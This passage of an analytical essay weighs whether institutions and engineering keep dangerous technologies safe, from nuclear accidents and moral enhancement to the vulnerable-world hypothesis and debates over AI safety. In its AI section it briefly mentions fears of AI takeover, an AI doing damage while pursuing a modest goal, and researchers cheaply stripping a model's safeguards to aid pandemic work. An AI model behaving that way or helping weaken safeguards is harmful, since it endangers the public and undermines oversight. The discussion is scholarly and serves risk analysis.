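Sagan's argument about backups has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose that a plant has three barriers against an accident and that each fails once in every 100 times that people need it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a flood, defeats all three at once, and that this happens once in 10,000 times. The total chance of failure is then

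0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101

This is about 100 times higher than before, even though the shared cause is rare and each barrier is as good as it was. If the flood would also defeat a fourth barrier of the same kind, adding that barrier would reduce the total only from 0.000101 to about 0.0001, or by 1 percent. Halving the chance of a flood would reduce the total by almost half.

Shared causes can be ordinary. In the 1980s an airliner flying from Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to each one without the rubber rings that seal them. Having three engines protects passengers well against random engine failures, but not against a maintenance mistake repeated on every engine. An engineer who looked only at how often single engines fail would have missed this risk.

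Backups can also lead people to take more risks. Dulac and colleagues write that managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 partly because its booster joints had a second seal in case the first failed. Both seals failed, and the seven astronauts died.

### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote that critique with two others, thinks both theories take too narrow a view of engineering. Perrow was right that backups add complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or add slack. They can also reduce the harm from accidents they didn't predict, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

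Leveson and her colleagues also argue that the Berkeley group never really tested Perrow's theory, because the systems they studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings in bad weather. This is a good criticism, although Rochlin and colleagues had described carrier operations as too complex for any one person to know in full. It also puts Leveson closer to Perrow than she sounds, since he too recommends simpler designs with more slack. They differ mostly over how often such a redesign is possible. Redesigning a system this way usually makes it worse in some other respect. Perrow reports, for example, that Canada's reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

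Leveson also argues that a safe system is different from a reliable one. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs and the software each worked as designed, but nobody had made sure that they worked together. More reliable legs or a second copy of the software wouldn't have helped.

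She therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in a method called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers first state what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming within a certain distance of each other. They then work out who or what enforces that limit at each level, from the machine up to the legislature, and what information each needs. An accident means that this control was inadequate somewhere.

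The deaths of seven people from contaminated water in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000 illustrate what the method adds. The province had closed the government laboratory that tested drinking water, and the private laboratories that took over didn't have to tell the authorities when they found bacteria. Officials were still responsible for safe water but no longer received the information they needed. A search for broken parts might have stopped at the well and missed this gap. However, almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure of control, so explaining Walkerton this way doesn't prove that the method would have prevented it. The best evidence would be a comparison of accident rates in similar organisations that do and don't use the method.

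### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Three later disasters are useful for judging whether institutions keep dangerous technologies safe, because people cite each of them on both sides.

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a safety measure that would use a slowing turbine to power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They ran the reactor at very low power, where it was unstable, and switched off some of its protective systems. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction, and the reactor exploded. Soviet engineers had noticed this flaw at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made the danger clear to the operators. Estimates of the eventual deaths range from at most 200 to 985,000, according to The New Atlantis, largely because people disagree about whether and how to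 count cancers from small doses of radiation spread over many millions of people.

Every safeguard failed at Chernobyl, including the practice of reporting bad news. That is why Russell compared people who dismiss warnings to Chernobyl's party committee. But engineers then modified the other reactors of the same type, and none has exploded since. Pinker could also argue that the accident isn't evidence against the institutions of open societies, because the Soviet Union had no free press or independent regulator.

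He couldn't say that about Fukushima. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Japanese plant's outside power. The backup generators started, but a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them, along with much of the electrical equipment. The flood was a shared cause of the kind in the calculation above, and it led to the meltdown of three reactors. In 2008 engineers at the company that ran the plant had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake and met a wave almost as high, but a different company had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. A meltdown was therefore not inevitable, even for a complex and tightly coupled technology.

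After Fukushima, Japan shut down its reactors and set up a more independent regulator with stricter rules. American plants bought portable pumps and generators. A single flood is less likely to destroy these than another generator in the same basement, so they do more to reduce the chance of a shared failure. The institutional reading predicts this correction, which came after an accident that had cost Japanese taxpayers 188 billion dollars, according to The New Atlantis. Radiation had killed perhaps one worker by 2018, while the evacuation killed many more people, so overcaution may have added to the harm.

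Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Software on the planes pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. Each plane had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. An extra check would have helped a great deal. Boeing hadn't told pilots about the software. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work, and that the company assured regulators that the software had performed well on a military tanker, although the tanker's version differed in important ways.

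Boeing and its regulators were slow to correct the fault. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the plane for well over a year, Boeing lost billions, and the redesigned software compares both sensors. Worldwide, flying went on getting safer. But the penalties evidently hadn't made Boeing's factories careful. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it, though nobody died.

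In each case somebody had useful information before the worst of the harm, but the people who could have acted on it didn't. Institutions did much better at preventing a repeat. Supporters of the institutional reading can fairly cite those later fixes as evidence, but their view also requires institutions to prevent the first disaster, and the record here is poor.

### How good habits decay

Ordinary people seem to run a dangerous system best when they repeat the same task thousands of times, see their mistakes quickly, have some slack, and can stop without asking permission or losing their jobs. Bennett, writing about the risk of nuclear war, says that learning from incidents has worked well where there are clear outcomes and near misses to study. It works worst for nuclear weapons, because governments have strong reasons to hide their close calls.

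Such care is expensive. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which The New Atlantis describes as a noted high-reliability organisation, needs more than seven times as many employees and consultants as a fossil-fuel station of similar output. Rochlin and colleagues watched one aircraft carrier lose just two weeks of training to save money, and judged that this visibly raised the risks to the crew. They also worried that the Navy's "can-do" attitude made officers slow to admit that a ship wasn't ready.

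Good habits can also fail within hours. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship during a demonstration for civilian guests, killing nine people on the ship. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, two crew members failed to question their captain, although their jobs required them to.

More often the decay is slow, because cutting back on safety usually does no visible harm at first. Suppose that a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that a budget cut raises it to 1 in 100. The managers still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without one:

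0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

By then they may well believe the money was wasted, and cut spending again. Dulac and colleagues describe something like this at NASA before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch. Meanwhile, past repairs made people complacent, and the safety programme shrank.

They suggest having somebody outside the organisation set safety standards that managers can't relax when they fall behind schedule. Insurers once did part of this work, but Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that cut its staff of property inspectors after finding it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing losses. Government inspectors can also miss hazards. In August 1985, eight months after Bhopal, a West Virginia plant owned by the same company leaked toxic gas, and about 100 people needed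 hospital treatment. Federal inspectors had visited shortly before and declared it very safe.

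## Must human nature change, or are institutions enough?

Good rules and careful habits work around people's weaknesses without removing them. The philosophers Ingmar Persson, of the University of Gothenburg, and Julian Savulescu, long based at Oxford, think these safeguards won't protect us for much longer. They argue that humanity needs *moral enhancement*, a change in people's moral dispositions that leads them to do less harm. Upbringing and education can achieve some of this, but Persson and Savulescu also want scientists to look for drugs, genetic changes and other biological methods. They made the argument in a 2008 paper and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

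### The case for changing people

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, start from the claim that it is easier to do harm than to do an equal amount of good. They point out that almost anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, while most drivers will never have a chance to save that many, because they would have to be nearby when those people were already in danger. They also compare a life to a house of cards, because taking away any one of the many things that keep a person alive is enough to kill her, while a rescuer secures only one of them.

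John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, found the claim "totally implausible". His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. The plane was carrying 290 people, about nine times as many as the gunman killed at Virginia Tech in 2007. Vaccination is a better example, because the eradication of smallpox still saves lives every year. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization's smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while spreading the disease would take much less time and knowledge.

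Persson and Savulescu seem right about individuals, who have more chances to kill than to rescue. But safety depends on what everyone does together, and far more people work to prevent harm than to cause it. In a later article, Persson and Savulescu accept a related point from the philosopher William MacAskill, that people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. They think this is counteracted by the fact that harm is easier to do.

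Technology makes the imbalance more dangerous. In the mid-twentieth century, a few governments acquired the means to destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do comparable damage this century, using biological weapons, nanotechnology or artificial intelligence. If so, a tiny fraction of humanity could cause a disaster. They call the worst case *Ultimate Harm*, making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No good deed could match it, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

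They also think evolution left people badly prepared for this power. Savulescu and Persson note in *Moral Enhancement* that for most of the past 150,000 years people lived in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools. Someone with a strong sense of fairness towards neighbours could do well in such a group without caring about strangers or the distant future. Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, summarises the result as a coordination problem. Dealing with climate change or weapons of mass destruction requires people and countries to make sacrifices for everyone's benefit, which they are currently very unlikely to do.

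Democracy doesn't remove these limits, because voters have them too. People in other countries and future generations have no vote, and a politician who asks for sacrifices on their behalf may lose to one who doesn't. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes Persson and Savulescu's fear that democracy "will bring history to an end in a different sense", by failing.

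The argument combines two different dangers. A few malicious people are enough for terrorism with a powerful weapon, whereas climate change happens if billions of ordinary people don't care enough. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* groups antibiotic resistance with climate change. Making everyone slightly more altruistic could help a lot with both of these problems, because it might be enough to change the result of an election. It would do much less to prevent terrorism if the few most dangerous people stayed almost as dangerous as before. But a carbon tax also works on selfish people, so people may be able to solve climate change without moral enhancement, even though it is the kind of problem that enhancement suits best.

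### Would moral enhancement work?

Persson and Savulescu admit that effective methods are a long way off. In 2008 they wrote that biological treatment of moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent". Their book discusses the hormone oxytocin, which seemed in some experiments to make people more trusting. In 2020 a large attempt to repeat the best-known of these experiments found no overall effect.

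Harris doubts that anyone could make such a treatment precise enough. A drug that weakened strong aversions might reduce racism, but it might also weaken the horror people feel at torture, which is part of being moral. Research on brain stimulation supports him. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* says the technique is likely to change particular capacities rather than morality as a whole, and not always for the better. For example, more empathetic people may treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders. That would worsen the partiality that worries Persson and Savulescu.

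Stronger moral motivation could also be dangerous in someone with terrible beliefs. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes improving morality from making people more motivated to be moral. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, thought they were serving a higher purpose, and more willpower would not have made them safer. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reasonably answer that effective enhancement depends on moral reasoning, but this means that a pill alone can't be enough.

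Harris prefers education and *cognitive enhancement* (improving people's ability to think). He observes that racism has declined dramatically over the past century through education, public disapproval and law, without biological intervention. Persson and Savulescu agree that teaching people the facts reduces racism, but they suspect that the underlying hostility often survives, and they cite the mass killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also note that Harris himself says people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More education may not do much for people who already know what is right but don't do it.

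Harris also objects on principle that people must be free to do wrong, quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even though earlier causes determine their choices, then causing them to choose well more often doesn't make them less free. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment can fully determine them either. They add that a kind person who could never bring herself to torture anyone isn't less free than a cruel one.

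This is a good answer about an enhanced person's thinking, but it leaves out who changed that thinking. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the people who carried out moral enhancement would have power over those they enhanced. He discusses the *God Machine*, an imaginary computer that would predict everyone's decisions and intervene only when someone was about to do something atrocious. Persson and Savulescu say that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that protecting victims would justify the restrictions. Sparrow draws on the view that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. He also thinks people are much more likely to use any real technology of this kind for ill than for good.

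### Who would enhance the enhancers?

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu said that if moral enhancement became safe and effective, there would be strong reasons to make it compulsory, because the people who most need it are probably the least likely to volunteer. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that it could work as intended only if everyone in society had it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports that many writers also fear that selfish people would exploit those who had become more altruistic.

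Countries would have the same problem. A government might reasonably fear that making its citizens gentler would encourage an aggressive neighbour, so each government would want the others to go first. Moral enhancement would then require the cooperation that its supporters hope it will bring about. Andersson (2014) makes an objection of this kind in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. If people are too selfish and short-sighted to make sacrifices for a stable climate, it is hard to see why they would make sacrifices to become less selfish.

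Persson and Savulescu accept that the people who need biological methods of moral improvement are the same people who would have to use them wisely. They could fairly answer that moral progress has always depended on people who needed it themselves. Flawed parents sometimes raise children who are better than they are, and a British parliament that included slave owners voted to abolish slavery. But those changes took generations, and the case for biological methods is that there may not be time to wait that long again.

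### Government for people who aren't angels

James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution, addressed a similar problem in his 1788 essay Federalist 51. He wrote that if men were angels, they would need no government, and that if angels governed them, the government would need no controls. Since neither is true, a constitution has to let the government control the people and also make it control itself. Madison proposed dividing power among officials who would each defend their own share, so that "opposite and rival interests" would make up for "the defect of better motives".

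Rivalry between officials answers the question of who controls the controllers better than Persson and Savulescu do, since it doesn't require the controllers to be good. But it protects only people who already have some power. Madison's constitution left slavery in place, and enslaved people held no office from which to resist it. Future generations hold no office either, so officials competing for votes today can all agree to shift burdens onto them.

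In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described places where people had kept shared resources from ruin themselves, without having to become selfless. Many economists had thought that herders on a common pasture would each add animals until they ruined it, and that only private ownership or state control could prevent this. The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, has had written rules for its commons since 1483. One rule let a family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter, which neighbours could easily check.

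Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several features. Everyone knew who could use the resource, the users could help change the rules, and they or people answerable to them did the monitoring. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Some of the fisheries she studied lacked most of these features, and the fishermen there failed to stop overfishing.

Her findings show that ordinary motives don't always ruin a shared resource, but they also fit Persson and Savulescu's view of human nature. She deliberately chose small cases, of 50 to 15,000 people, and in many of them the users knew one another. Persson and Savulescu think evolution prepared people for this kind of cooperation. Countries have sometimes cooperated on a larger scale, as when they agreed to phase out CFCs. However, a village can start with a small fine when a herder cheats because it has lost only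 a little grass, whereas a small first penalty is no use against someone whose first offence could kill millions.

### Better behaviour with the same genes

Pinker makes a broader historical case for norms and institutions in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Murder rates in western Europe have fallen at least tenfold since the Middle Ages, probably too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Violent impulses seem to remain, since most university students in surveys he cites admitted to imagining killing someone. In his view, people became less violent because states punished violence, trade made other people more valuable alive, and people learned self-control. Persson and Savulescu even quote his estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society.

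The decline in violence that Pinker describes is a problem for anyone who doubts that institutions are enough, because people achieved it without biological moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so destructive that a single outbreak of violence could now wipe out all life. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepts Pinker's trends but says they describe the average person with average technology. He argues that the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. He thinks Pinker is betting that morality will improve faster than this danger grows, and he is less optimistic.

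The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that Persson and Savulescu misunderstand how evolution shaped morality. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people's hostility to outsiders is flexible, growing stronger where strangers bring disease, violence or competition for food, and weaker where life is secure. If so, public health, policing and economic growth can make people's morality more inclusive. The campaigns against slavery and cruelty to animals are hard to explain if evolution confined human sympathy to the tribe.

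In a 2019 reply, Persson and Savulescu partly accepted this explanation, but denied that it could account for the belief that all people are moral equals. Buchanan and Powell have the stronger case about most people, but not about the most dangerous ones. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, recruited trained scientists in Japan, one of the safest and richest countries in the world.

### The vulnerable world

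Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development, described a harder case for both sides in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is much like the present, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries can't reliably solve shared problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed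 them too.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than 20 billion dollars in today's money, but Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars. Nuclear weapons are hard to make for reasons other than the price of energy, and nobody created those obstacles to protect us.

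Nielsen imagines a planet where this kind of luck runs out. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen fire and would find the idea absurd. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could light the sand with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The fire would spread, taking more oxygen from the air. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be in great danger without any warning from its own history.

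One reassuring reply is that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, someone or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen thinks this works for accidents but not for research. Natural processes arrange matter at random and have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, while a scientist who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He calls the view that no such easy way exists the *Friendly World Hypothesis*, and says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. He now takes both this view and its opposite seriously. Nobody can test either in the usual way, since they concern every technology that people might ever invent.

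Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need two new capacities. States would have to be able to stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global authority would have to settle the most serious conflicts between states. He illustrates such extreme policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and is monitored by "freedom officers". He presents the panopticon as a last resort for a world in which the danger is both likely and close.

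His remedy is institutional, but it does little to support the institutional reading of "safe by default", which relies on existing laws and norms. Pinker thought that citizens of democracies would never put up with a monitored camera in every bedroom, and this remedy might require something close to that. He also blames warnings about "bioweapons assembled in teenagers' bedrooms" for pushing governments into pointless surveillance. That complaint is fair if the danger is imaginary, but it doesn't help us decide whether the danger is real.

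Nielsen is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are other ways out. But he is struck by how little harm companies such as Apple seem to have done, though they hold more information about ordinary people than the East German secret police ever did. He thinks there is plenty of room to design better surveillance systems, because most have had little outside oversight or competition. He suggests working towards "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. Madison's problem would be severe here, because a government that could stop anyone from preparing a massacre could also stop anyone from organising an opposition. Doing so permanently would also be an irreversible harm.

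### Changing motives or restricting access

A made-up example shows how much either approach would have to achieve. Suppose that 800 people in the world would attempt a catastrophe and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent

| People who would try | Each person's yearly chance of success | Yearly risk |
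|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 800 | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Halving the number of dangerous people still leaves a risk of one in three every year. Cutting it to 8 brings the risk below 1 percent, and the result is the same whether the other 792 no longer want to cause a catastrophe or can't get the means. The last row shows that a tenfold reduction from each approach has the same effect as a hundredfold reduction from one of them. But even a risk of 0.8 percent a year adds up to 55 percent over a century.

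Changing motives on this scale would be very difficult. Nobody knows who the 800 are, so a treatment would have to reach almost all of the world's 8 billion people. About 84 percent of children get a first dose of measles vaccine. A perfect moral treatment with the same coverage would miss 128 of the 800, leaving a yearly risk of 12 percent. The risk would be higher if dangerous people were more likely to refuse treatment. Persson and Savulescu suggest making men more like women in empathy and aggression. About nine in ten murder suspects worldwide are men. If men made up the same share of the 800, and treatment made them as dangerous as women, 160 dangerous people would remain, leaving a yearly risk of 15 percent.

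Moral enhancement might remove most of the people willing to cause a catastrophe by changing the average person only modestly. Suppose that this willingness follows a bell curve, as height does, and that the 800 are the people beyond some extreme point. Shifting the whole curve by 0.8 standard deviations would then cut their number to about 8. For men's height, that shift would be about 6 centimetres, which is large but not implausible. But this works only if the most dangerous people are an extreme version of everyone else. If they are dangerous because of a cult or a rare illness, changing the average might not affect them at all.

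Restricting access is easier when a weapon needs a rare material. Governments can guard enriched uranium and plutonium because few places produce them, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon. The restrictions fall mostly on laboratories, power companies and the military, so most people never notice them.

If a weapon needed only ordinary materials and knowledge, the authorities would have to watch everyone. Suppose a monitoring system correctly flagged 99 percent of the 800 attackers and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other people. It would catch 792 of them, the same reduction as in the example, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or about 10,000 for every real attacker. The loss of liberty would depend mostly on what happened to those 8 million, since a quick check of their purchases would be far less intrusive than locking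 them up as a precaution.

Even tight restrictions leave a few people with access. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The motives of people in such jobs matter a great deal, but employers can vet a few thousand staff without changing human nature. They can also require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the most dangerous material, as the American military does with nuclear weapons. If one in 10,000 staff would misuse the material, the chance that two chosen at random would both be willing is one in 100 million, though it is higher if willing staff can arrange to work together.

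## Does AI become safe through ordinary engineering and commercial pressure?

Vetting staff works when only a few people handle a dangerous material, but AI companies sell their systems to millions of customers. People who expect AI to turn out safe therefore rely mostly on engineers to find and fix faults, as they did in aircraft, and on companies to avoid selling anything that would frighten customers away.

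### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun argues that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he dismissed the fear that a superintelligent system would take over as soon as somebody switched it on. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and sent it across the ocean untested. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

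The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun comparing present worries about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojets in 1920. He expects repeated refinement to make AI safe, "as with every new technology", and accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people in the process.

TIME's editors added a note that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun already allows for some harm, so the note doesn't refute him. But learning from accidents is acceptable only if people can recover from each one. After the Comet crashes, the authorities could ground the aircraft and look for the cause. LeCun's critics deny that every accident with advanced AI would be recoverable.

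LeCun also proposes a design in which developers would hard-wire objectives so that the system couldn't produce any output that broke its guardrails. He thinks writing the guardrails is manageable because it resembles writing laws for people. But legislators keep rewriting laws as people find loopholes, and Russell's point that designers leave out things they care about applies to guardrails as much as to goals.

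He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He attributes that wish to species that live in hierarchies, and says that orangutans are intelligent but lack it. This is a fair answer to the claim that an intelligent machine must want power. It doesn't address a machine that does damage while pursuing a modest goal, which is closer to what happened in 2026.

### AI as a normal technology

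Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they think people will adopt it gradually and keep control of it, and they expect its large effects on society to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

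Their reason is that a new ability has no economic effect until somebody builds a product around it, companies reorganise their work to use it, and regulators allow it. For example, the first public power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to rearrange the whole factory to benefit from them.

Slow adoption should help with safety, because a hospital that introduces a diagnostic system one ward at a time can catch the system's mistakes before they reach every patient. But slow adoption is only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they use it to argue about jobs. Their separate argument about misuse relies on *resilience*, meaning defences spread across society so that no single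 failure is enough to cause a disaster.

They contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Fraudulent emails show the difference. A request for a polite message about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the sender is a criminal, so restricting the AI system would either block honest customers or miss the fraud. A bank that confirms large payments by telephone stops the fraud no matter who wrote the email.

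This works well for fraud, where a bank loses some money and then improves its checks. It is less reassuring for a pandemic, since defences against one take years to build and have to work the first time. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into harsher and less effective measures. They think existing institutions can cope with AI, but only if people strengthen them soon.

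Self-driving cars are the best example for the view that ordinary engineering and commercial pressure make AI safe. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The harm was visible, everyone knew whose car it was, and a regulator already had the power to act. Cruise's rival Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

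The forum post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

### What customers notice and what they don't

Nielsen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that most of the protection has to come from outside the AI system. He disagrees with them about whether there will be enough time to build it, and he doubts that companies will pay for it.

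The main example in Nielsen's 2026 essay of market pressure making AI safer is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. It quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. He says this humiliation helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better ways of controlling what their systems say. One is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a system's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which customers, governments and journalists preferred.

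People worried about dangerous AI supplied much of the motive for the early research on the technique, and commercial interest then spread the result to hundreds of millions of users. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, traces the technique to work by Paul Christiano in the mid-2010s and says that the arguments for this kind of research came largely from people outside the market.

Nielsen argues that this success made AI more dangerous overall. Polite chatbots sold very well, which attracted money and talent to a race towards *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thinks such systems would speed up the discovery of destructive technologies along with useful ones. For example, the same understanding of viruses that helps doctors deliver gene therapy could help somebody start a pandemic.

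Nielsen doesn't expect guardrails to prevent this for long, and compares relying on them to fighting fires with safer matches. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars they could make a freely available language model much more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Armed forces and some open-source developers will also want systems without the restrictions.

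Customers don't pay companies to prevent this kind of harm. It might stay hidden for years, and nobody could trace it to a single product, because it would come from the general advance of knowledge. Nielsen expects companies to take credit when AI designs a drug, but doubts they will accept responsibility when someone uses related know-how to design a weapon, especially if that person uses a system the companies don't control.

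He concedes that for every asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects that responding to problems as they arise will also work well for AI in the short term, so people who worry about extinction will mostly seem wrong. He thinks this approach fails only if AI's abilities grow faster than institutions can adapt. As an example of a sudden jump, he cites the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that it would never go off.

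The answer depends heavily on whether cheap and devastating technologies can be discovered, which Nielsen considers very likely. He admits that people's intuitions about this vary with their background, and that the debate still relies on toy models. He points out that leading scientists in the early twentieth century used different simple models and reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide would warm the climate. Better models eventually settled that question, but no comparable model of ASI exists.

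He goes further than his argument requires when he says that many people working on alignment (making AI do what its developers and users intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. His claim depends on the assumption that the companies would have developed AI much more slowly without their work. That is plausible for chatbots, because an offensive one can fail quickly, as Tay did. It is less clear for systems that write software or control weapons, whose buyers may care less about offensive language.

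### A plea to the optimists

In The Roots of Progress, Crawford addresses people who like technology and are tempted to dismiss warnings about AI. He wants them to admit the risks, look for more and work out solutions, an attitude he calls *solutionism*. He thinks safety mechanisms will be part of progress in AI, just as seat belts were in cars and clinical trials were in medicine. Even someone who finds rogue machines implausible, he says, should worry about a simple bug in software that runs power plants or cargo ships.

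He is more hopeful than Nielsen because he thinks people now take more care in advance. AI companies, for example, were already checking for many kinds of harm when their products were only chatbots and image generators.

Crawford also has a political argument. The public is already worried, so optimists who dismiss the danger lose credibility and leave others to write the rules. He fears that regulators would then treat AI as they treated nuclear power, approving almost nothing for decades. He prefers the US transport department's approach to self-driving cars, which let companies introduce them step by step. This is good political advice, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. He knows that companies sometimes use safety as a pretext, joining sincere campaigners to keep out competitors. LeCun has the same suspicion about AI. According to El Destape's *Está delirando* (2026),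 he worries more about big companies shaping regulation to protect themselves than about extinction.

### Can safety work make the fall worse?

Crawford and Nielsen both want more safety, though of different kinds. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that more of it could be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her grip. The chalk won't stop her falling, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend who gave it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has the same four steps:

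1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

They don't apply this to aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. Even if the checklists did lead to bigger planes and worse crashes, the benefits of air travel would still outweigh the harm.

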